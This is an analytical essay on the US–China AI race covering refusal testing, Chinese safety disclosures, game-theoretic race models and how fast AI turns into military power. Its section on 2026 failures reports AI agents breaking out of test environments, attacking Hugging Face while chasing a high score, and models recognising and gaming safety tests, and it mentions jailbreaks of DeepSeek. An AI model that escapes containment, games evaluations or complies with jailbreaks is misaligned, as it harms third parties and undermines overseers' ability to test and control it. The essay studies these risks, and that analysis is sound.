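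This also complicates comparisons between open and closed models. In July, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any classifiers switched on. It ran the Chinese ones from downloaded weights without extra screening, and warned that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services might give different results. Ticong, in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, describes the same use of downloaded weights in the 2025 test. The comparison is realistic for an attacker, who can choose the least protected version, but it is a less fair measure of how carefully a Chinese company protects its own service. However, the China Media Project's researchers jailbroke DeepSeek on the company's website, where its "risk control system" was presumably running.

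OpenAI's gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, so comparing it with R1-0528 helps separate the effect of open weights from that of poor refusal training. If the 8% is an average across all four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, far below R1-0528's 94%. So DeepSeek could probably have trained R1-0528 to refuse much more often and still published its weights. Huawei and Zhejiang University later made a version of R1 that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong.

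But users can remove gpt-oss's refusals too. The danger comes from publishing the weights of a capable model, whichever country its developer is in. A company can fix a closed model for all its users at once, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic's strongest safety argument for a wide lead is based on the risks of open weights. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model stays behind classifiers and account checks until an open-weight model catches up. UK AISI's estimate for hacking is that defenders have about four to seven months to prepare, and a lead of 12–24 months would give them longer. The argument weakens if Chinese labs stop publishing their best models, as Anthropic says they are starting to do. Those labs could then come closer to the frontier without making its most dangerous abilities available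 to everyone. Concordia AI's newsletter reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September, which suggests that Z.ai has become more cautious about releasing everything at once.

### What Chinese labs publish about safety

Anthropic writes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. It doesn't name the labs or give an American figure. The count is also crude, because a lab that published one result for one old model would count the same as a lab that published results for every release.

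SemiAnalysis made a more detailed count in 2026, examining 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis did not count general statements that a company had tested a model. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

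The 3.6% figure somewhat exaggerates the lack of testing. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis included 116 research models and did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its flagship and released seven smaller versions would therefore be counted as testing one model in eight. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable percentage for American companies, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major releases.

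Some testing isn't included in these counts. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, evaluated 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025 and found serious risks. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it anonymized most of the results, so users can't tell which models to avoid. That same month, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published tests of frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) call this a significant step forward but judge China's safety field far less mature than America's. They add that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

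The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, also rates the leading American companies above the Chinese ones. In its winter 2025 index, all the Chinese companies got a D and no company scored above a C, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. But reviewers said China's binding rules on content labeling and incident reporting made its companies more accountable on some points.

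By July 2026, a company's nationality was a poorer guide to its safety. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one American, one Chinese and one European company. The institute also asked Anthropic to reverse a change to its safety framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the seven reviewers relied largely on public information. Companies that disclose little therefore tend to score badly, whatever they do in private. xAI, an American company, ignored the institute's survey, as did China's DeepSeek and Alibaba.

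### American failures in 2026 and the problem of control

American labs had a better record on refusals, but they still had serious failures of another kind in 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR investigated the incident, and Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* attributes it largely to agents pursuing a high score by unintended means. The Australian government also said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express.

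OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed various security incidents involving their agents, although no general federal rule required them to, as Colville notes. The disclosures are evidence for both sides of the argument, because leading American labs had built agents they couldn't reliably contain but were open about the failures.

Chinese models have similar problems. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) cites a US security firm that says Kimi K3 broke out of a British government cyber-testing environment. The article also mentions similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The number of known incidents can't show which country's models are easier to control, because Chinese labs are more secretive. Many withhold details of their internal safety tests, according to Colville, and China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity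 incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

Refusal tests measure whether a model will help a person with harmful intentions. Control concerns whether the model stays within the limits its developers and users set, even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A model could refuse every question about weapons and still break into a computer system because that was the easiest way to finish a legitimate task. Training it to recognize forbidden requests doesn't prevent this, because the request is harmless, and classifiers that look for dangerous questions may also miss it.

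Concordia AI monitors models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

Control is also harder to test, because a capable model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning, for example, included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. Good test results may therefore become less reassuring as models in both countries improve.

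The tests support Anthropic's claim that leading American models are harder to misuse than most Chinese ones, particularly for biology and when users can't download the weights. They don't show that American labs would be better at controlling transformative AI. Control gets harder as models become more capable, because a model that is better at hacking has more ways to escape a test environment, and the leading country will face that problem first. A wide lead could still help if American labs used the time to solve it, but whether they would depends on how they respond to competition, which refusal rates don't measure.

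## Formal models of AI races

Anthropic claims that a close contest makes everyone careless. This is a claim about incentives, which tests of existing AI systems don't measure. Nobody can run the contest twice with different leads, so economists and political scientists study the question with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models give Anthropic's claim some support, but in several of them one side's lead also makes its rival more reckless.

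### *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

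Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader's best choice follows in four steps:

1. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times what that success is worth to the laggard.
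2. To win instead, the laggard must make up the lead by cutting its own safety below s − D. Its AI then works with a probability just under s − D, so that is the most it can expect.
3. Overtaking therefore pays if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.
4. A leader that is safer than D/e loses the race, and one that is less safe takes extra risk for nothing. It therefore chooses s = D/e, or total safety if D/e is more than 1.

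In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a leader with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the lead is 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. The model therefore supports Anthropic's case for a US lead, as long as enmity stays the same.

In this model, a lead of 1 equals the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The lead can therefore be converted into months, assuming each additional bit of safety takes the same time. If full precautions take two years and enmity is 0.5, a four-month lead leaves a 67% risk and a 12-month lead leaves none. If they take five years instead, a 12-month lead leaves a 60% risk and a 24-month lead 20%. Whether Anthropic's 12–24 months would be enough depends on how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows.

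*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the team with the lower score sometimes wins. The formula D/e holds exactly only when there is no luck. More luck usually makes a race safer, because a team is less sure to gain from cutting corners.

### Why the rival's hostility matters

Export controls might increase the lead and the enmity together. If both double, D/e stays the same and so does the risk:

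| Change | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Lead quadruples | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Lead and enmity both double | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Lead quadruples and enmity doubles | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Enmity has to grow by the same factor as the lead to cancel the benefit completely. If the lead grows from four months to 12, enmity has to triple. Enmity can't exceed 1 in this model, so it can triple only if it starts at one third or less. Enmity between Washington and Beijing is probably higher than that already, in which case added hostility would cancel only some of the benefit of the larger lead.

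The idea that controls would make China more hostile comes from the security dilemma, a concept in international relations. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), following the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes it as a country's effort to protect itself that provokes a response and leaves both sides worse off. Washington might restrict chips to gain time for safety work, but Beijing can't see that intention, only that its companies have fewer chips and that the leading American lab calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favorable terms from authoritarian states. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that even a perfectly safe American victory would be very bad for China, which is what a high value of e means.

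Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a claimed lead in missiles backfired. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to discourage the Americans from competing. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

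*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. It also warns that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

The models treat enmity as a fixed number, so they can't show how much chip controls raise it. A close race might also make the two governments more hostile. Beijing's response to American policy is better evidence on this point than the models are.

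### The result that Jeffrey Ding cites

In a footnote to his critique in ChinAI, Ding says he isn't convinced that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. He quotes a passage from *Racing to the Precipice* in which adding teams makes the race more dangerous in some conditions and safer in others. But the passage is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead.

In one version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The effect of extra teams depends on how much capability varies compared with the speed a team can gain by cutting corners. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 56% risk for two teams and 72% for five. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. With the wider range, only weak teams cut corners, and the strongest of five teams is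 much less likely to be weak than the stronger of two.

Ding's general caution is still reasonable, and the effect of enmity is better support for it.

In the same version of the model, with two teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. The lead doesn't appear in the formula because neither team knows what it is. This matters for Anthropic because a lead can make a lab more cautious only if the lab knows about it, and in 2026 estimates of how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was ranged from two months to eight. An American lab that has to allow for a lead of only two months may feel nearly as much pressure as if its lead were really that small.

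Better information doesn't always help in these models. If the two teams are close and luck plays little part, learning how close they are makes both cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can't respond to each other. In their own model, two companies keep advancing until they decide to stop, and each can see whether the other has stopped. If they see this immediately, both stop at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, one possible outcome is that both race until disaster. If each also strongly suspects that the other will never stop, that is the only possible outcome. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

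### A laggard that gambles

A country that is behind may take risks it wouldn't take if it were level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In its model, if the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't cut corners unless it catches up.

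Between bitter rivals, a moderate lead could therefore be more dangerous than either no lead or a very large one. The model isn't calibrated in months, so it can't be used to predict whether a Chinese lab 12–24 months behind would gamble or give up.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired up volunteers, who chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The experimenters predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference.

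In an exploratory analysis, players made fewer unsafe moves when they were ahead and more when they were behind. This fits Anthropic's view of leaders, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect of being ahead was a slight increase in unsafe moves. The opponent's behavior had a clearer effect. An unsafe move by one player raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80–90%. Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries.

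### The KU Leuven model

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modeled two countries that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. The seven researchers work mainly at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two are also at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Their model has four parameters. The first is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard. The second is the winner's advantage, W, which is 0 if the loser does just as well as the winner and 1 if the winner takes everything. The third is the harm from losing control, C, measured against the value of winning safely. C can be greater than 1 because no victory could make up for human extinction. The last, σ, is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and who would build it first.

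A country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. Pausing slows a country down but doesn't take it out of the race, so a leader that is far enough ahead can pause and still probably win. Depending on the parameters, there are four outcomes:

| Outcome | Leader | Laggard | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear losing control more than losing the race. |
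| Trust | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the leader does | Both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will race. |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are level. |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a small chance to overtake it. |

Preemption is close to Anthropic's description of a neck-and-neck race. But a bigger lead can turn it into Subversion instead of Safe Harmony. When the leader pauses, the laggard pauses too only if

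C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

Here P is the leader's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and it rises with the capability gap. If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, C has to be at least 1.6 when the countries are level and at least 3.9 when the gap is 0.3. A country that is far behind has little chance of winning safely, so it gives up little by gambling.

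Suppose the gap is 0.3 and both countries put C at 3. The leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard stops racing if it comes to see a catastrophe as bad enough to put C at 3.9 or more. It also stops if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, because that lowers the threshold for C to about 2.5. If the gap widens to 0.5, the laggard keeps racing, because the threshold rises to 4.1.

In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha made this argument against Amodei's September essay. He called the essay "a Subversion document" because it assumes China will keep racing and tries to stop it with export controls, while giving only one sentence to sharing AI incident data with Beijing. He also quoted Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which in the model amounts to setting W at its maximum. American officials who talk this way give China a reason to keep racing.

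Sinha is right about what ends Subversion, but Anthropic could reply that, under the formulas, a wider lead makes the laggard's racing much less dangerous, even though it doesn't persuade the laggard to stop. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If only the laggard races, with a gap of 0.3, it wins 18% of the time and the risk is 2.7%. With a gap of 0.5, it wins 3% of the time and the risk is 0.4%.

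That answer assumes the race ends once one country has superintelligence, an assumption Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation. In Anthropic's scenario where the US has a wide lead, China builds equivalent systems a year or two later, and those could also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both countries became less careful, because each got less of the benefit of its own caution.

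Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Most of their evidence comes from American polls, Western scientists and the US and UK governments. China is the laggard in the contest Anthropic describes, so the Chinese government's view of the danger matters more.

### Several American labs in the same race

Most of these models treat each country as a single player. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place. If two American labs are a month apart, a Chinese lab two years behind has no effect on how much safety the leader chooses. The American labs might be less hostile to each other than to a Chinese one, which would make the leader safer, but they would still have some reason to cut corners on safety.

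Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the effect of competition in a hypothetical race between three labs, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that is better than human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power they use for research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%.

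The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only part of the way and the benefit is much smaller. The wide lead doesn't slow the American companies by itself, so Amodei's case depends on his reply that one law could bind them all. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model the labs still race as fast as before.

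### What a lead is worth if the leader slows down

Gan also modeled an American-style leader and a follower six months behind, again using assumed numbers. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which Gan calls diffusion. At first, diffusion provides 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the time it needs to catch up is longer than its original delay by a factor of

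(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion contributes 3.9 times as much as research, the factor is 2, so a leader that is six months ahead can pause for 12 months before the follower draws level.

If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, or copying American models, as Anthropic argues, they would struggle to make progress during an American pause. The US could then pause for longer than the length of its current lead before Chinese labs caught up.

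In Gan's full model, the leader gains far more from pausing than from widening its lead:

| Scenario | Longest pause before the follower catches up | Global chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | None | 80% |
| Leader pauses | 12 months | 29% |
| Leader pauses; follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Leader pauses; diffusion is half as fast | 15.2 months | 18% |

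Slower research represents tighter chip controls, and slower diffusion represents better protection of American methods. Either reduces risk, but most of the reduction comes from the pause, which Anthropic's wide-lead scenario does not include.

All of these percentages assume that the danger ends for both countries when the first one finishes. If both countries pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7% under this assumption, but 79% if each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes.

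A pause by both countries could last longer than one by the leader alone, as long as each could detect cheating in time. Gan's results partly support Anthropic's claim that safety talks go best when the United States has a large lead. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could secretly catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

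But a lead can also make an agreement less attractive to the follower. In Gan's main example, the two countries expect equal shares of power if they race, and an agreement stays worthwhile to both for almost 19 months. If the leader expects 55% of the power instead of 50%, that period falls to less than 11 months, because the follower has less to gain from keeping the agreement and more to gain from breaking it.

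## Historical evidence on how fast technology becomes national power

In the formal models, power goes to whichever country finishes first, but a real government has to put AI to use before it gains anything. Anthropic writes that when a model acquires a new ability in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can field that ability "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding thinks the history of technology suggests this will take decades. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly.

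Ding writes in ChinAI that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have overhyped AI's role in drones. Ukraine is also fighting for its survival, so its pace is a poor guide to how fast a peacetime army will change.

### How electricity spread

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has many different uses in many industries, and works best when other technologies change along with it. The last feature explains much of the delay between a technology's invention and its full effect on productivity. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Factories gained little by simply replacing a steam engine with an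 electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which meant rearranging the whole plant.

Armed forces were also slow to put new technology to use. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar relied on a discovery from 1888 but became important only in the Second World War.

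Ding and Dafoe compared electricity with the submarine, a narrower invention of the same period, to check that these delays came from electricity's breadth and not just from military conservatism. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Russia kept fairly close to Britain in submarines but fell far behind in electrical communications. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from radio messages and captured 100,000 men.

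The Russian military had tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity, and its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send officers to study them. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. Ding and Dafoe conclude that an army can master a narrow technology with a small group of specialists, but needs a strong civilian industry to master a general-purpose one.

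The submarine comparison gives Anthropic some support, because a model that finds software flaws is a single tool that an army could adopt long before reorganizing itself around AI. Anthropic and Ding could both be right, since Anthropic's claim is about individual abilities like this one and Ding's is about the whole transformation. The problem is that Anthropic also uses the fast adoption of individual abilities to argue that the overall balance of power will shift quickly.

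Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that one case is limited evidence, that AI differs from electricity in important ways and that newer technologies may be spreading faster.

### China's "diffusion deficit"

If Ding is right, the country that spreads AI most widely will gain the most from it, even if another country builds the best model. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he uses the Soviet Union as a warning. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national output on research than any other country, and it produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But the CIA had found in 1969 that average Soviet technology lagged behind the West's in every major branch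 of industry. Soviet productivity growth slowed soon afterwards.

Ding thinks China has the same weakness, which he calls a "diffusion deficit". China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. Its businesses have been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. Ding also counted the universities able to train average AI engineers, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States in 2020–2021. He included a university if at least one of its researchers had published at a leading AI conference.

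His main example against the 2028 paper is that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite large providers such as Alibaba. This matters because a company that already keeps its records in the cloud can connect a model to them fairly easily, while a company that uses its own old computers may have to replace them first.

These figures make it less likely that Beijing's AI+ program would compensate for weaker models, as it does in Anthropic's neck-and-neck scenario. But the figures are getting old, and the university count gives small and large departments equal weight. China has also spread high-speed rail and mobile payments quickly. Ding regards these as exceptions, but they suggest that China can move fast when the state builds something itself or consumers want it.

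Ding (2023) also told a Senate committee that his argument mainly concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Hacking is one of those. In a forthcoming paper on the military side, he finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its army and industry.

### Why AI might spread faster

Amodei expects AI to change the economy "far faster" than earlier technologies did, because it can replace human thinking more generally and help build better AI. Whether it does will depend on how many of the delays that slowed electricity also slow AI.

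| What slowed electricity | Example | Can AI avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | Factories needed new motors and layouts. | Yes for software, which needs no new factory. No for drones. |
| Scarce skills | The US military got a corps of electricians in 1898, eight years after an officer proposed one. | Partly. A model that does engineering makes human engineers less of a bottleneck. |
| Missing inventions | Central power stations needed the steam turbine. | Partly. AI can write software quickly, but physical inventions still need testing. |
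| Resistance to change | Naval officers saw radio as a threat to their authority. | Mostly no. |

The point about skills damages Ding's case the most. If models can do the work of average AI engineers, it matters much less that China had 29 suitable universities and the United States had 159. The number of copies of a model each country can run, which depends on compute, would matter more. Anthropic's emphasis on chips would then be right for adoption as well as for research.

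Physical products take longer. Bauschard points out that an army that wants AI-driven drones still needs minerals, factories, trained engineers and supply chains. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and Amodei similarly warns that a surge of AI discoveries in medicine would overwhelm that process unless governments reform it.

Even software companies have to reorganize to use AI. Ding cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and their main job became designing the environment the agents worked in. Ding asks how long such changes would take across a whole economy or army.

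But only a few AI companies need to make these changes for AI to accelerate its own development. A country could therefore gain a large lead in AI research while most of its businesses were still learning to use last year's models. That lead would strengthen its hacking capabilities much faster than its manufacturing.

### Adoption in 2026

The Pentagon is a good test of how quickly a large military can adopt AI. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its 3 million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The number of people using AI at the Pentagon rose from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in the year to May 2026 (Smith 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). In September the portal had over 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It had reached about two thirds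 of the staff within ten months, far faster than the Navy adopted radio.

The number of users is a poor measure of military strength, however. In Ding and Dafoe's view, an army that buys one dynamo has not electrified. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes early users who liked the portal for writing memos and making slides, and others who doubted that it would do much more. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reports that about half a million people were "power users" by September. There are also signs of deeper use. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the portal had more than 100,000 custom agents by July. The Pentagon was also testing agents that do some of the paperwork for approving new software, so AI may remove some obstacles to its own adoption.

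The Pentagon's target is close to the "weeks" in Anthropic's paper. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the latest AI models be available within 30 days of their public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that he made this a "primary procurement criterion" in the third AI strategy in about four years. Officials must also report their deployment speed monthly, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Yet in the same order Hegseth said he expected AI to redefine warfare over the next decade.

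Results have been slower than the target. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that xAI's Grok joined the portal only on 31 August, together with ChatGPT, although Hegseth had announced Grok's addition in January. OpenAI had planned to add ChatGPT in July. The delay shows that a military can take more than seven months to install software that the public already has. It isn't a direct test of the 30-day rule, because adding a new supplier can involve contracts and security checks that updating an existing model doesn't.

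The growth in Anthropic's revenue shows that businesses are buying AI quickly too. But buying AI is only the first step. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code without significantly speeding up the company's progress, much like the factory that replaced its steam engine and left everything else in place. Ding told the Swiss bank UBS that diffusion is hard to measure, and suggested watching whether job postings for machine learning engineers increase in a given sector.

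Cybersecurity is the clearest case of fast adoption. Firefox's developers could put Mythos Preview to work quickly because they already had the code, the skills and a way to send updates to users. Adoption within "weeks" is therefore realistic for hacking and repairing software, but there is much less evidence for it in other areas of military power.

### Surveillance, DeepSeek and exports

Anthropic's evidence on China is mostly about how the state wants to use AI. Its main example is Xinjiang, where security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to control ethnic minorities. This shows that Beijing is willing to use AI for repression. It also suggests that the police can adopt AI quickly even if Chinese businesses are slow to do so.

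But the authorities built that system with much weaker AI than the models of 2026, so a US lead of 12–24 months in frontier models wouldn't take it away. Anthropic worries that better models would make surveillance cheaper and more sophisticated, for example by reading everyone's messages instead of searching them for keywords.

Chip controls probably couldn't prevent that either. A basic monitoring system might read 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, per day for each of a billion people. Reading takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so a model that uses 48 billion parameters per token, like Meituan's LongCat, would need about 10²⁴ operations a day. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ a day, so the system would need about 28,000 H100s. That is 1–2% of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates was equivalent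 to about 2 million H100s. More elaborate surveillance, with agents that investigate individual people, would take more computing power.

Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. These purchases are evidence that the army can get technology from private labs. Anthropic doesn't report how many units use the models or how well they work, and the Pentagon's experience shows that an army can have a model without fighting any better. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of many of its models, so the army could have downloaded them without buying anything.

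Anthropic adds that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats abroad stifle dissent. Ding responds by citing the internet scholars Yoo and Mueller, who doubt that a Chinese-style internet would make other governments repressive. But their argument is about governments "that have not already embraced authoritarianism", while Anthropic's example is about autocrats, who would find facial recognition useful without any persuasion. The objection is much stronger against Anthropic's broader fear that a Chinese lead would strengthen repression around the world. For that to happen in a democracy, its government would have to want to use the technology for repression, and its courts and voters would have to allow it.

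### Would Beijing get a Chinese Mythos first?

Anthropic states as fact that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the CCP "would have had first access" to it. Ding sees "some validity" in this claim because China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might require AI labs to share what they have with the government.

According to a study that Ding quotes, the rules don't make clear who counts as a provider of network products, how closely a researcher can work with one before the law applies, or how serious a flaw must be before someone has to report it. The study also found that Chinese researchers still contribute to vulnerability disclosures, and that the responsible ministry probably couldn't handle all the reports the rules seem to require.

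Reporting flaws is also different from handing over the model that finds them. A lab that reported 100 flaws would give the government 100 possible ways into other people's systems, but not the means to find the next 100. If the lab published the model's weights, foreign defenders would get the model at the same time as Chinese hackers.

The reporting rules are therefore weak support for Anthropic's claim, but the claim doesn't depend on them alone. Chinese labs operate under the party's jurisdiction, and one that built such a powerful model would find it hard to refuse a request for early access. Beijing could probably get the model before foreigners did, but it might not know to ask in time. The amount of harm would depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and Ding isn't convinced that it does.

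### Chip controls over two years or ten

Anthropic's policy depends on both when transformative AI arrives and how long it then takes to change national power. Ding's research suggests that even if the systems arrive in 2028, most of their effects could come ten years later.

A lead in models matters less if adoption is slow. Suppose the United States gets transformative AI 18 months before China. If the technology then takes two years to spread through the American economy, China would have to adopt it in six months to finish at the same time. If it takes the United States ten years, China would have eight and a half, which is only 15% less time. So when adoption is slow, a modest advantage in its speed could cancel the whole lead. In that case, measures to speed up US adoption would deserve as much attention as chip controls, but the 2028 paper recommends none.

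The drawbacks of the controls also grow with time. Ding warns that besides spurring on China's chip industry, the controls may lead it to rebuild its supply chains so that future controls can't reach them. Neither effect is likely to matter much by 2028, when Huawei's output should still be tiny compared with Nvidia's. By 2036 both could matter a great deal, and Washington might have used up its leverage before AI became decisive.

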